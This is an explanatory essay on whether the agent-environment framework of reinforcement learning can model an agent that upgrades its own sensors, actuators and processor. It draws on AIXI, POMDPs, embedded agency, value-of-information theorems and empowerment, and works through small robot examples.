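# Whether an agent that upgrades its own hardware, sensors and actuators falls outside the agent-environment framework

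## What does the agent-environment framework describe, and what does it leave out?

The agent-environment framework is the formal model that researchers in reinforcement learning, decision theory and the mathematics of artificial intelligence most often use for something that makes decisions over time. It divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which returns an observation after each action. The agent may be a program, a robot, an animal or a person, and the environment is everything else. Only actions and observations pass between them.

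A real robot computes on a processor, sees through a camera and moves things with motors, and in principle it can replace any of these with a better one. The framework has no obvious place for that hardware or for its replacement. Bill Hibbard (2012) pointed this out in *Model-based Utility Functions*, in a short remark at the end of a section on agents that modify themselves. Whether he found a small gap in the notation or a fault in the whole framework depends on what exactly the framework contains.

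### Definitions

At each time step t, the agent sends an action from a finite set A and receives an observation from a finite set O. Together, A and O form the interface. The history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). The notation ha means h followed by an action a, and hao means ha followed by an observation o. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history.

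The theory needs three more ingredients to pick out a good policy, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) explains for general readers. The environment model ρ(o | ha) is the agent's probability for observation o if it takes action a after history h. The utility function u(h) scores each history between 0 and 1. It scores histories rather than states of the world because the history is the only information the agent has. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later utility by multiplying a utility n steps away by γⁿ, which also keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends.

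Two lines then define value:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max v(ha), with the maximum over all a in A

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), with the sum over all o in O

The upper line gives the value of a history h, which is the utility of h plus the discounted value of the best next action. The lower line gives the value of an action, which is the probability-weighted average of the values of the histories it may lead to. Each line depends on the other, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures. If there is a last step, the branching stops there, and the value of a history at that step is its utility. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

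A small example shows how the recursion works. A robot has two steps to fetch a parcel. The parcel is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door, and opening either door permanently locks the other. The action set A contains look, open left and open right. Looking switches on a camera, which identifies the correct door 80% of the time. The observation set O contains "camera says left", "camera says right", "parcel" and "no parcel". A history that ends in "parcel" has utility 1, and every other history has utility 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

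The calculation works backward from the last step. Suppose the robot has looked and the camera has indicated the left door. Opening the left door now yields the parcel with probability 0.8, so that action is worth 0.8. Opening the right door is worth 0.2, and looking again is worth 0 because a look never produces a parcel. The history so far has no utility of its own and the best action is worth 0.8, so the history's value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The value is the same if the camera indicates the right door, so looking first is worth 0.72. Opening a door straight away yields the parcel half the time and leaves nothing to gain at the second step, so it is worth 0.5, and the robot looks first.

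### AIXI and the POMDP

In the parcel case the probabilities were given, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings needs another source for them. The most ambitious proposal is an agent called AIXI, which Hutter (2003) put forward in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a mathematical definition of the AI problem. AIXI's environment model covers every computable environment. Each program that turns actions into observations counts as a hypothesis, and a program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI discards programs whose output conflicts with the history and runs the value recursion on the weighted mixture of the rest, using a reward inside each observation as the utility. The only assumption Hutter makes about the true environment is that a computable distribution generates it. No computer can run AIXI,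 which is an ideal agent assumed to compute its value formula exactly and without using any computing resources. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, and names the uncomputability of both AIXI and the measure as the main difficulty. Hutter also constructed a bounded version, AIXItl, which outperforms any agent limited to computing time t and program length l. Its own computing time is of the order t · 2^l, and for programs of only 100 bits 2^l is already about 10³⁰.

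A more practical version of the framework specifies the hidden states that produce the observations. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account of this version, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds a set of hidden states, a function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and another that gives the probability of each observation in the resulting state. Rewards depend on states and actions. Because the agent never sees the state, it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation.

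Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four cells. The third is the goal and the other three look alike. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds 9 times in 10 and otherwise goes west, or stays put if a wall blocks the way. If it begins equally unsure among the three plain cells, moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second try with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. These probabilities form a belief state, which contains everything in the history that is relevant to the current state, so the policy can use the belief state alone. Kaelbling and colleagues also stress that the model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. The parcel robot looked first because looking improved its next choice, even though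 the look itself earned no reward.

### The missing machine

The framework leaves out the time and memory needed to compute these values. In the parcel case, each step allows at most 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of action and observation, so a two-step tree has at most 144 branches, which a person can work through by hand. With the same A and O and ten steps, the bound is about 62 billion. A robot with a slow processor would still be working through them when somebody else took the parcel. In the formula, each step begins only when the agent has its answer, so the agent's speed makes no difference to v(h). The formula also sets no limit on memory. The history grows by one action and one observation at every step, and the agent retains all of it.

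In Hutter's formal model, the agent and environment are separate Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write on tapes. They share one tape for actions and another for observations, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. An action can therefore alter anything in the environment's workings, but it cannot add cells to the agent's work tape or make the agent's machine run faster. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' division of mind from matter. Its actions respond to what it observes, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the same comparison in *Embedded Agency*, where an imaginary player called Alexei knows the game only through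 the screen and controls it only through the buttons. Alexei tries to do well in the game but has no occasion to improve his own brain, because it is not part of the game.

Other formalisms include the machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines an agent's value as V(l, M, E), where l is a program, M the architecture that executes it and E the environment. The same program may act sooner and do better on a faster M, and V can reflect this difference, whereas the recursion for v(h) has no M. However, M is fixed for the whole run, so a designer can use V to compare machines, but the notation does not yet describe a program that swaps its own M for another.

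The framework also leaves out changes to the interface. The maximum over actions and the sum over observations use the same sets, A and O, at every step, so no action can enlarge either set. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticizes the whole model on this ground, arguing that a well-defined boundary between agent and environment also fixes in advance what kinds of interaction can take place across it.

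### Sensors and motors as part of the environment

The framework counts some of an agent's hardware as part of the environment. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on agents that learn from reward, Sutton and Barto (2018) advise treating a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware as environment, along with a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. The boundary therefore marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A robot may know precisely how its arm behaves and still be unable to make it behave differently just by deciding to. Only the decision rule remains on the agent's side.

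One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It uses its battery level to choose between searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring it one, and going home to recharge. The battery is inside the robot's body, but it is part of the agent's environment, just as the cans in the corridor are.

The parcel robot already follows the convention. Its camera appears in the calculation as 0.8, which is part of the environment model, and the unreliable motors of the robot in the four cells appear as 0.9. Changing the camera changes its number but not the recursion, and the calculation has no such number for the processor.

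Under a strict reading of the rule of arbitrary control, the processor should also be part of the environment, since no robot can double its clock speed at will. Sutton and Barto do not list it there. If it were, the environment would compute the agent's next action, which is odd because the maximum in the recursion is taken as if the agent chose that action freely from A. The closest the chapter comes to this subject is a comment that some actions may be purely computational, such as choosing what to think about. Such actions let an agent direct the computing power it has, but the comment does not cover acquiring more.

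Sutton and Barto do not insist on one position for the boundary. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's boundary belongs at the pedals and steering wheel, where the tyres meet the road, at the muscles, or at the choice of destination. They leave open whether any of these is right in some deeper sense. But the choice has consequences. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a processing step between the raw sensor data and the part that learns. The optimal value function will generally differ depending on whether that step counts as part of the agent or the environment. So anyone who moves the boundary to accommodate a piece of hardware should not expect the optimal values to stay the same.

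### Hibbard's remark

In his 2012 paper, Hibbard proved that an agent that evaluates policies with a form of the value recursion will not choose to change its own policy, provided that it switches only for a strict gain and that the environment can neither read nor rewrite its program. But he observed that the framework does not include the agent's physical implementation, which the agent may modify to compute more, observe better and act more effectively. He suggested including a model of the implementation in the environment model, so that the agent could predict the effects of modifying it.

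The remark is three sentences long and includes no formula. It has a partial precedent in the same paper, where agents in toy worlds of Boolean variables learn how their own actions interfere with their observations. Hibbard's agents also have a motive to keep their view of the world clear, and perhaps to improve it, because they draw their utility from what they infer about the world rather than directly from what they observe. Hibbard took up the problem again in the 2014 book and proposed an agent that models itself.

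How much the suggestion achieves depends on the agent. AIXI cannot follow it exactly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is more powerful than any environment in its own mixture, so it does not consider environments that contain a machine running AIXI. An agent that can only approximate its value formula, because its time and memory are finite, has a more practical problem. Its model of its own implementation has to fit inside that implementation, along with its model of everything else.

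The 2014 book divides the resources an agent may want into those for observing, acting and computing, and upgrades can be divided the same way. For observing, the parcel robot might get a camera that makes fewer errors, or a sensor that detects weight through a closed door. For acting, it might get steadier motors or a key to the locked door. For computing, it would get a faster processor or more memory, which would let it search deeper in the same time.

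These changes fit the framework to different degrees. The better camera and the steadier motors change probabilities that the environment model already contains. The weight sensor and the key add observations and actions that O and A don't include. The faster processor doesn't change anything the framework's symbols represent.

### Three senses of "outside"

The claim that a self-upgrading agent falls outside the framework can mean several things, and an upgrade may fall outside it in only some of these senses. One is that the framework cannot describe the change. The action set A and the observation set O must be complete before the first step, but a key that makes a new movement possible seems to require a larger A than the one fixed at the start.

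Falling outside the framework can also mean that the agent has no way to evaluate the upgrade. If the action set A includes "fit the faster processor" and the observation set O includes a message that the work is complete, the recursion will assign that action a value. But the value may have nothing to do with speed, because v(h) is defined as the result of a finished calculation, however long the calculation takes.

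Falling outside the framework can also mean that the boundary between agent and environment no longer holds. Suppose a robot in a corridor opens its own casing to replace the memory board that stores its history, and the board slips and is damaged. The robot's next action now depends on the damaged board, whereas in the framework it depends only on a policy applied to the true history. The robot's environment model may have included the chance of a slip, and the robot may have judged the risk correctly before it began. The accident has still affected the decision rule other than through an observation, which cannot happen in the framework.

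## Can new sensors and actuators be written into the framework?

When a robot picks up a camera halfway through a job and starts to receive new signals, a designer can keep the interface fixed, with the same action set A and observation set O throughout. Building on Sutton and Barto's convention that the robot's body belongs to the environment, the designer makes the body part of the environment's hidden state, treats "pick up the camera" as an ordinary action, and lets later observations depend on whether the robot holds the camera.

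### A camera in two rooms

Suppose a robot works in two rooms, west and east. A parcel lies in one of them and never moves, and a camera lies on the floor of the west room. The state consists of the robot's room, the parcel's room and whether the robot holds the camera, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

The action set A contains stay, cross and pick up. Crossing takes the robot to the other room, along with the camera if the robot holds it. Picking up works only in the west room while the camera is on the floor, and otherwise changes nothing. The observation set O contains "blank", "parcel" and "no parcel". After each action, the new state fixes the probability of each observation:

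| Camera | Parcel | "blank" | "parcel" | "no parcel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the floor | in the robot's room | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on the floor | in the other room | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| in the robot's hand | in the robot's room | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| in the robot's hand | in the other room | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Without the camera, the robot observes "blank" after every action, so if it starts out thinking the parcel is equally likely to be in either room, its belief doesn't change. Suppose it starts in the west room and picks up the camera. The next observation already comes from the camera. If that observation is "parcel", Bayes' rule raises the probability that the parcel is in the west room from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the robot stays and observes "parcel" again, the probability rises to 0.94, assuming that the camera's errors are independent.

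The environment model ρ(o | ha) covers the change without new notation, because the same function ρ can give different probabilities for different histories. After any history in which the robot has not picked up the camera, the probability of observing "parcel" after staying is 0. After the history (pick up, "parcel"), it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

One of Hibbard's toy worlds already contains a rule of this kind: o = if b then c else s, where s is a variable in the environment and b and c are parts of the agent's action. An agent that sets b therefore observes c instead of s. The camera's rule has the same form, with "the robot holds the camera" in place of b. The state has to include whether the robot holds the camera because the camera stays in its hand from one step to the next, whereas b lasts for a single step.

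### A hammer

An actuator works the same way, except that the transitions change instead of the observations. In this example, a hammer is on the floor of the west room and a nail is in the wall of the east room. The state consists of the robot's room, whether the robot holds the hammer, and whether the nail is up or flush, which again makes 8 states. The actions in A are stay, cross, pick up and swing. The observations in O are "nail up", "nail flush" and "no nail", and the robot always observes the right one by touch.

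If the robot swings in the east room while the nail is up, it drives the nail in with probability 0.9 if it has the hammer and 0 if it doesn't. In every other state, swinging has the same effect as staying. So the robot can swing from the first step, but swinging does nothing until it has fetched the hammer. *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) describes this as the typical convention, in which the agent may take any action in any state, and an action that makes no sense there has no effect.

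*Polynomial Functors* (2023), a textbook on the mathematics of interacting systems, builds a similar model of a person picking up a piece of chalk. The person's hand can be up or down and can press or not press. The chalk always responds to pressure, but it follows the height of the hand only while the person is holding it. The chalk's set of possible inputs therefore grows when the person grasps it, while the person's interface stays the same.

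These constructions need more states as the number of devices grows. A world with the camera, the parcel, the hammer and the nail has 32 states, and each further device that the robot may or may not hold doubles that number, so twenty more devices multiply it by about a million.

### Signals that must exist from the start

The hammer and camera examples work because the designer knew about both devices in advance and put "swing" in A and "parcel" in O before the robot had either one. In general, A and O must have room from the first step for every signal that a future device could accept or send.

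One way to make room for new sensors and actuators is to pad the observation set O and the action set A with unused symbols. This does not change the value recursion. An unused observation has probability 0, so it adds nothing to the sum over O. An unused action can have the same effects as staying, in which case it has the same value and leaves the maximum over A unchanged, provided the utility function treats the two labels alike. Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, pad a set of five actions to eight by repeating the fifth under three new labels.

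The padding can be smaller than the full list of future commands because ρ(o | ha) depends on the history, so the same symbol can have different effects at different times. It can mean "swing" while the robot holds a hammer and "turn" while it holds a key. The action set A then needs only enough symbols for the commands available at any one time.

Another option is to leave "swing" out of the available actions until the robot has the hammer. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* that standard Markov decision processes, which are POMDPs whose state the agent can see, already allow each state its own set of feasible actions. They study a harder case, in which the available actions vary at random from one visit to a state to the next. They turn this into an ordinary Markov decision process by including the currently available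 set in the state. This can multiply the number of states by 2^m, where m is the number of actions in a fixed base set from which every available set is drawn. The method hides "swing" from the agent until it is useful, but the designer still has to put it in the base set.

Majeed and Hutter pad the list of actions so that they can replace each action with a code word, which the agent sends one symbol at a time. Twenty binary symbols can specify any of 1,048,576 actions. A buffer between the agent and the environment returns dummy observations until the code word is complete. Majeed and Hutter prove that a near-optimal policy for the coded problem is also near-optimal for the original one, although the agent has to plan over more steps. If code words can be any length, an alphabet of two symbols is enough for an unlimited number of commands. A new device then needs new code words but no new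 symbols, and sensor readings can also be encoded.

The extra steps matter when the environment keeps changing while the agent spells out an action. A robot that needs 20 steps to spell out "brake" may hit a wall at step 12, even though the buffered model would pause the environment until the word was finished.

Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* gives a more general reason to think that fixed action and observation sets, A and O, are enough. It reports that, under current physics, the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. Hibbard considers it reasonable to assume that A and O never grow larger than the environment's capacity. A store of N bits has 2^N possible states, so the number of distinct signals could be far greater than 10¹²⁰, but it would still be finite, as the argument requires. The argument shows only that large enough sets exist,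 and a designer can't learn from it what any of the symbols will do.

### Devices that nobody has listed

A designer who cannot list the devices in advance can still fix A and O, but cannot write down the environment model. The hammer's 0.9 came from knowing what a hammer is. The designer has no such number for a symbol reserved for an unknown device, so the agent must learn what the symbol does by trying it. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) raises a related objection to combining every action set that an agent will ever have, because this requires knowing all the sets beforehand and the best policy for the combined set may not be the best for each set separately.

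Hou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent can learn which commands work without being given a list of them. Their neural network produces strings of up to 64 bytes, and a decoder turns each string into a number, a list, a piece of text or some other value. The environment executes the value or rejects it. A rejection gives the agent a reward of −0.1 and leaves the environment unchanged. They used the same network design for a locked-door maze that accepts integers, a grid that accepts pairs of numbers, and a pole-balancing task that accepts a force. After separate training on each task, the agents succeeded in 36 of 60 test episodes in the maze, 50 of 60 in the grid and 29 of 60 in pole-balancing.

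There are about 10¹⁵⁴ strings of 64 bytes, so the designer doesn't need to reserve a symbol for each device. But the search can be wasteful. On the grid, the environment accepted only about 1% of the strings that the agent produced in training, which the agent could tolerate because nothing moved while it tried again. Hou and colleagues did not add a device partway through a run, so their experiment shows how an agent can discover an interface but does not test how it copes when the interface grows.

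An agent may never discover a missing action, however long it searches. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies an agent that does not know all its possible actions but has a special "explore" action that may reveal one. In the simplest example, the agent knows that exactly one better action exists and what reward it gives. The chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. These chances shrink so quickly that the probability of never finding the action is one half. More generally, some algorithm can guarantee near-optimal results if the chances of finding a single missing action add up to infinity, but none can if their sum is finite.

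This result favors a fixed alphabet. An agent that tries strings at random from a finite set has the same chance of success each time, so the chances sum to infinity over unlimited tries and the agent can eventually learn to do well, although with 10¹⁵⁴ strings this may take a very long time. The result also separates what the agent is unaware of from what the model leaves out. Halpern and colleagues' full model contains a fixed set of actions, and only the agent is unaware of some of them, so the framework can describe the situation even when the agent cannot.

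### Interfaces that grow

Other researchers let the sets themselves change. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) represents the agent's life as a sequence of decision processes, each with its own action set Aₜ. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019), Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues add new actions between episodes, with no upper limit on their number. They give the example of a robot that receives new control components during its lifetime.

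Chandak and colleagues assume that every possible action, present or future, corresponds to a point in a hidden space, and that nearby points have similar effects. Their agent learns an approximate map of this space. One part of its policy picks a point on the map and a second part finds an available action that matches it, so when new actions become available, only the second part has to change.

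The assumption also limits how much the agent loses by having only the current actions. Its best policy falls short of the best policy that could use every possible action by at most γLεR / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward, L measures how quickly effects change from point to point, and ε measures how far apart the available actions are. As new actions fill the space, ε shrinks and the shortfall disappears. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 90 × LεR, so it is informative only when the actions are already close together.

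A gripper that moves slightly further than the old one fits this assumption well, but a robot's first hammer may not. Chandak and colleagues accept that there is little hope of reusing experience if new actions are unrelated to earlier ones. Their model also keeps the set of states fixed, and the new actions come from an unknown outside process. It therefore describes a robot upgraded by its owner more naturally than one that upgrades itself.

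*Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (Spivak, 2026) uses a tree to model an interface that the system's own outputs can change. Each node lists the outputs the system can produce and, for each output, the inputs it can then receive. Each pair of output and input leads to another node, which may have a different list. An ordinary fixed interface is a tree with the same list at every node. In one example, a server's client can at first only log in or quit, but after a successful login it can send queries, change data or log out. Spivak also mentions a sensor that loses a channel through damage and an organism that gains a prosthetic limb.

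For the robot, "pick up" would lead to a node whose outputs include "swing", which is closer to how people would describe getting a hammer. The lists can also grow with no overall maximum. But the modeller still has to specify the interface at every node, so the tree does not account for a device the modeller did not list.

### Miles's objection

Miles thinks the standard encoding misrepresents what happens. When the robot picks up the camera, the encoding moves it to another "layer" of states, where its actions work as before but its observations are richer. Miles calls this "ontologically problematic" because the agent is now in a completely disjoint set of states although the world has hardly changed. He objects to the encoding of the hammer for a similar reason, since the hammer gives the robot new actions but should not really change the set of states.

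The camera example has two such layers, with four states in which the camera is on the floor and four in which the robot holds it. But crossing from the west room to the east room also takes the robot from one set of four states to another, and nobody objects to that. The layers look like separate worlds only if each state is a label with no internal structure. If a state is a combination of variables, picking up the camera changes only one of them. The rule for crossing is the same in both layers, so the designer writes it only once.

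The objection has more force against learning methods that store a separate estimate for every state. An agent using one must learn its way around the rooms again once it holds the camera, because none of its old estimates apply to the new layer. The encoding also treats "the robot holds the camera" as the same kind of fact as "the parcel is in the west room", and doesn't mark the camera as one of the agent's own sensors. Miles's alternative formalism makes that distinction by giving each agent its own sets of sensors and actions.

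These are reasons to prefer a different notation, but the framework still describes the camera and the hammer, however awkwardly, because it assigns a probability to every observation after every history. It can do the same for any sensor or actuator whose signals can be put into a finite code, including devices nobody has thought of yet, although somebody still has to supply or learn the probabilities for those. The construction covers the robot's body, but not the code or memory that selects its actions.

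## How would an agent work out what a better sensor or actuator is worth?

Once a device is part of the environment's hidden state, fetching it is an action like any other, and the agent can compare the value of fetching it with that of the best alternative. For a sensor, the agent mainly has to calculate the value of information, which is its expected utility when choosing with the extra observation minus its expected utility when choosing without it.

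A camera reading raises the parcel robot's chance of opening the correct door from 0.5 to 0.8, so the reading is worth 0.3, or 0.22 after discounting for the step it takes to look.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example with money. Two horses are equally likely to win a race. A bet on either one wins $1 or loses $2, so its expected value is −$0.50 and the best choice is not to bet. But horse A wins three times in four if it rains, and horse B wins three times in four if the sun shines. A bettor who first hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the favored horse and expect to gain 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25, so the forecast is worth $0.25. The forecast would be worth nothing if the bettor were going to decline the bet whatever the weather.

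### Why free information can't hurt an ideal agent

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short version of the proof. Let g(k, j) be the probability of observation k multiplied by the expected utility of action j given that observation. An agent that chooses without observing must take the same action in every case, and gets

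max over j of Σₖ g(k, j).

An agent that observes first can choose a different action for each k, and gets

Σₖ of max over j of g(k, j).

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because the informed agent can choose the same action every time. It is larger unless one action is best after every observation. In the horse race, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

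One of the assumptions Skyrms lists behind the proof is that observing something doesn't disturb it. He gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it's dry by lighting it, which uses it up. A similar assumption is that knowing the answer doesn't change how good the outcomes are. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but not after learning who the villain is.

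The proof also requires a single-agent problem, or at least one in which nobody has arranged the outcomes based on what the agent will choose to observe. In another of the counterexamples, a predictor has put money in one of two boxes. If she predicted that you would check whether it was raining, she put $1 in the black box; otherwise, she put $2 in the white box. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do check, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by your present estimate. Checking therefore lowers your expected payoff, even though the weather has no bearing on the money.

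Finally, the agent must be certain that it will respond correctly to what it observes. Neth argues that no rational agent should be certain of this, and that an agent with doubts may have to refuse free information. Suppose the bettor might hear the forecast and draw the opposite conclusion. A bet on the wrong horse has an expected value of −$1.25, so the bettor should refuse to listen if the chance of this mistake is greater than 1/6. A known chance that the forecast itself is reversed doesn't have the same effect, because a bettor who reasons correctly would allow for it and at worst would not bet.

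An ideal agent can account for the chance that a new camera is unreliable, but the proof doesn't cover cases where fitting the camera might damage the way the agent forms beliefs. The proof also doesn't cover a limited agent, which needs time and memory to process extra readings and so may have good reason to refuse a better camera.

### Comparing two sensors

Good's theorem applies when the agent keeps its old sensors and adds another. If a new sensor replaces an old one, the agent needs a way to compare them. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell provides one. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) dates the theorem to 1951.

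The comparison depends on the idea of a garbling. Sensor Y is a garbling of sensor X if somebody could imitate Y by taking X's readings and altering them at random, without consulting the world again. In symbols, there must be probabilities M(y | x) such that

P(y | s) = Σₓ M(y | x) · P(x | s) for every state s.

Blackwell proved that one sensor is at least as useful as another for every utility function if and only if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that its readings can be reproduced by randomly altering the first sensor's readings without further information about the world. For example, a camera that identifies the correct door 80% of the time is a garbling of one that does so 90% of the time, because reversing one in eight of the better camera's readings at random gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. So any agent that could have either camera for free would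 do at least as well with the better one, whatever its goal.

Many pairs of sensors have no such ranking. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that if the first sensor is strictly better under one utility function and the second is strictly better under another, neither can be a garbling of the other.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a bridge, which is equally likely to be sound or broken, or by a detour. Crossing a sound bridge is worth 1 and trying to cross a broken one is worth 0. Detector X beeps at every broken bridge, but also at 40% of sound ones. Detector Y never beeps at a sound bridge, but misses 40% of broken ones. The robot's expected utility depends on the detector and on how good the detour is:

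| | Detour worth 0.8 | Detour worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Detector X | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Detector Y | 0.80 | 0.56 |

A robot with a good detour will cross only if it is sure the bridge is sound, and only detector X can make it sure of that. A robot with a poor detour will cross unless it is sure the bridge is broken, which only detector Y can establish. X is worth 0.06 to the first robot and nothing to the second, and the reverse holds for Y. So an agent can't, in general, rank sensors before it knows what it wants.

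### Hibbard's Boolean worlds

Hibbard's 2012 paper contains two small worlds in which the rules are explicit enough to put numbers on a sensor. The first has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. They change as follows:

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value otherwise

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

"r xor v" is true when exactly one of r and v is true. The agent has two sensors, o and p. Normally o shows s, p shows v, and neither shows r. Part of the agent's action is a guess at r, called a. The agent's utility is 1 when a equals r and 0 otherwise.

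The agent has to discover these rules during a training period. Apart from occasional random changes, its two readings usually repeat a seven-step sequence. Two Boolean variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven positions, so the agent infers a third variable that it can't see.

Hibbard doesn't calculate what each sensor is worth, but his rules let us do so. Since r is always the previous value of s, an agent with sensor o knows r exactly and scores 1.00 per step. An agent with only p can take the xor of its last two readings, which is right 99% of the time, so it scores 0.99. An agent with neither sensor and no recent readings scores about 0.5. An agent with both sensors scores 1.00, the same as with o alone.

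Now suppose that the agent can install a missing sensor, that doing so takes one step in which it earns nothing, and that the sensor works fully from the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a score of x on every step from now on has a total value of x / (1 − 0.9) = 10x. If the same scores begin one step later, the total is 9x. The agent's options are then worth the following:

| Sensors it has | Install nothing | Install p | Install o |
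|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 5.0 | 8.91 | 9.0 |
| p | 9.9 | – | 9.0 |
| o | 10.0 | 9.0 | – |

An agent that has neither sensor and can get only p should install it, because the value of installing it is 8.91, compared with 5.0 for going without. It should still install p if installation takes six steps, which reduces the value to 5.26, but not if it takes seven, which reduces it to 4.74. Once it has p, it should refuse o, because o would improve each later step by only 0.01 and the agent would give up 0.99 now to get it. So the value of a sensor depends on which sensors the agent already has.

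The refusal doesn't conflict with Good's theorem, because the theorem assumes that information is free, and here the agent has to stop guessing while it installs o. If it could go on guessing with p during installation, installing would be worth 0.99 + 9.0 = 9.99 and it would accept. It would also accept the original offer if its discount factor were above 0.99, because the small improvements in later guesses would then add up to more than the reward it loses during installation.

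In Hibbard's second world, the agent has to predict a variable, s, that it can observe. The hidden variables r and v act as a counter, and s keeps its value for three steps out of four and takes a random value on the fourth. The agent scores 1 when its previous guess matches the current s. If it can see s, it is right on three steps and right half the time on the fourth, so Hibbard gives its long-run average as (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it can't see s, the average is 0.5. The 0.875 figure requires the agent to see the current s before it guesses the next one. But Hibbard defines the framework so that the agent acts before it observes, which means it would have to predict two steps ahead and would average 0.75, still better than it would do without the sensor.

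These calculations assume that the agent knows what a sensor will show before it has the sensor. In the first world, it would need to have learned somehow that p shows v and that v follows r.

### Longer legs and steadier motors

An actuator that adds actions and takes none away can't lower the maximum value the agent can achieve, because the agent chooses from a larger set of actions. Whether the actuator is worth fetching depends on how long it takes to fetch and how much the agent will use it.

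Suppose a robot moves one square per step toward a goal 8 squares away, and reaching the goal has utility 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight there is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The robot could instead spend 2 steps fitting legs that move it up to two squares per step, then reach the goal in 4 more. That plan is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the robot should fit the legs. If the goal is 4 squares away, both plans take 4 steps and are worth 0.66. If it is 2 squares away, walking is worth 0.81 and fitting the legs first is worth 0.73.

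The new legs must also be able to do what the old ones did. If they could move only two squares at a time, the robot could never stop on a goal 7 squares away, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Steadier motors change the probability that an action succeeds instead of adding new actions. If each attempted step succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, each square between the robot and its goal multiplies the value by 0.9q / (1 − 0.9(1 − q)). For a goal 8 squares away, motors that succeed half the time give a value of 0.20, and motors that succeed 90% of the time give 0.39. A two-step repair that raised the success rate from 50% to 90% would be worth 0.81 × 0.39 = 0.32. This is more than 0.20, so the robot should make the repair. A faster processor would not change any of these numbers.

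### Empowerment, a measure without a goal

An agent that doesn't yet know its goal might want to judge its equipment in some other way. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, propose a measure called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actuators to its own sensors through the environment. In symbols, n-step empowerment is

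max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; oₙ), with the maximum over all probability distributions of action sequences.

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the final observation carries about the actions. The calculation measures how much the agent's actions could affect what it later observes, though the agent doesn't actually send a message. In this version, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) reviews later versions that let the agent react to observations along the way.

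*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when each action has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose the robot with one-square legs stands in a long corridor, can see which square it is on, and can stay, go left or go right. In four steps it can reach 9 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. With the longer legs it can reach 17, which gives 4.09 bits. If it couldn't see where it was, its empowerment would be 0 with either pair of legs.

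The measure therefore depends on sensors and actuators together. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a grid with a box. If the agent can push the box, seeing it increases empowerment near the box, because the agent can tell more outcomes apart. If the box is immovable, seeing it makes no difference.

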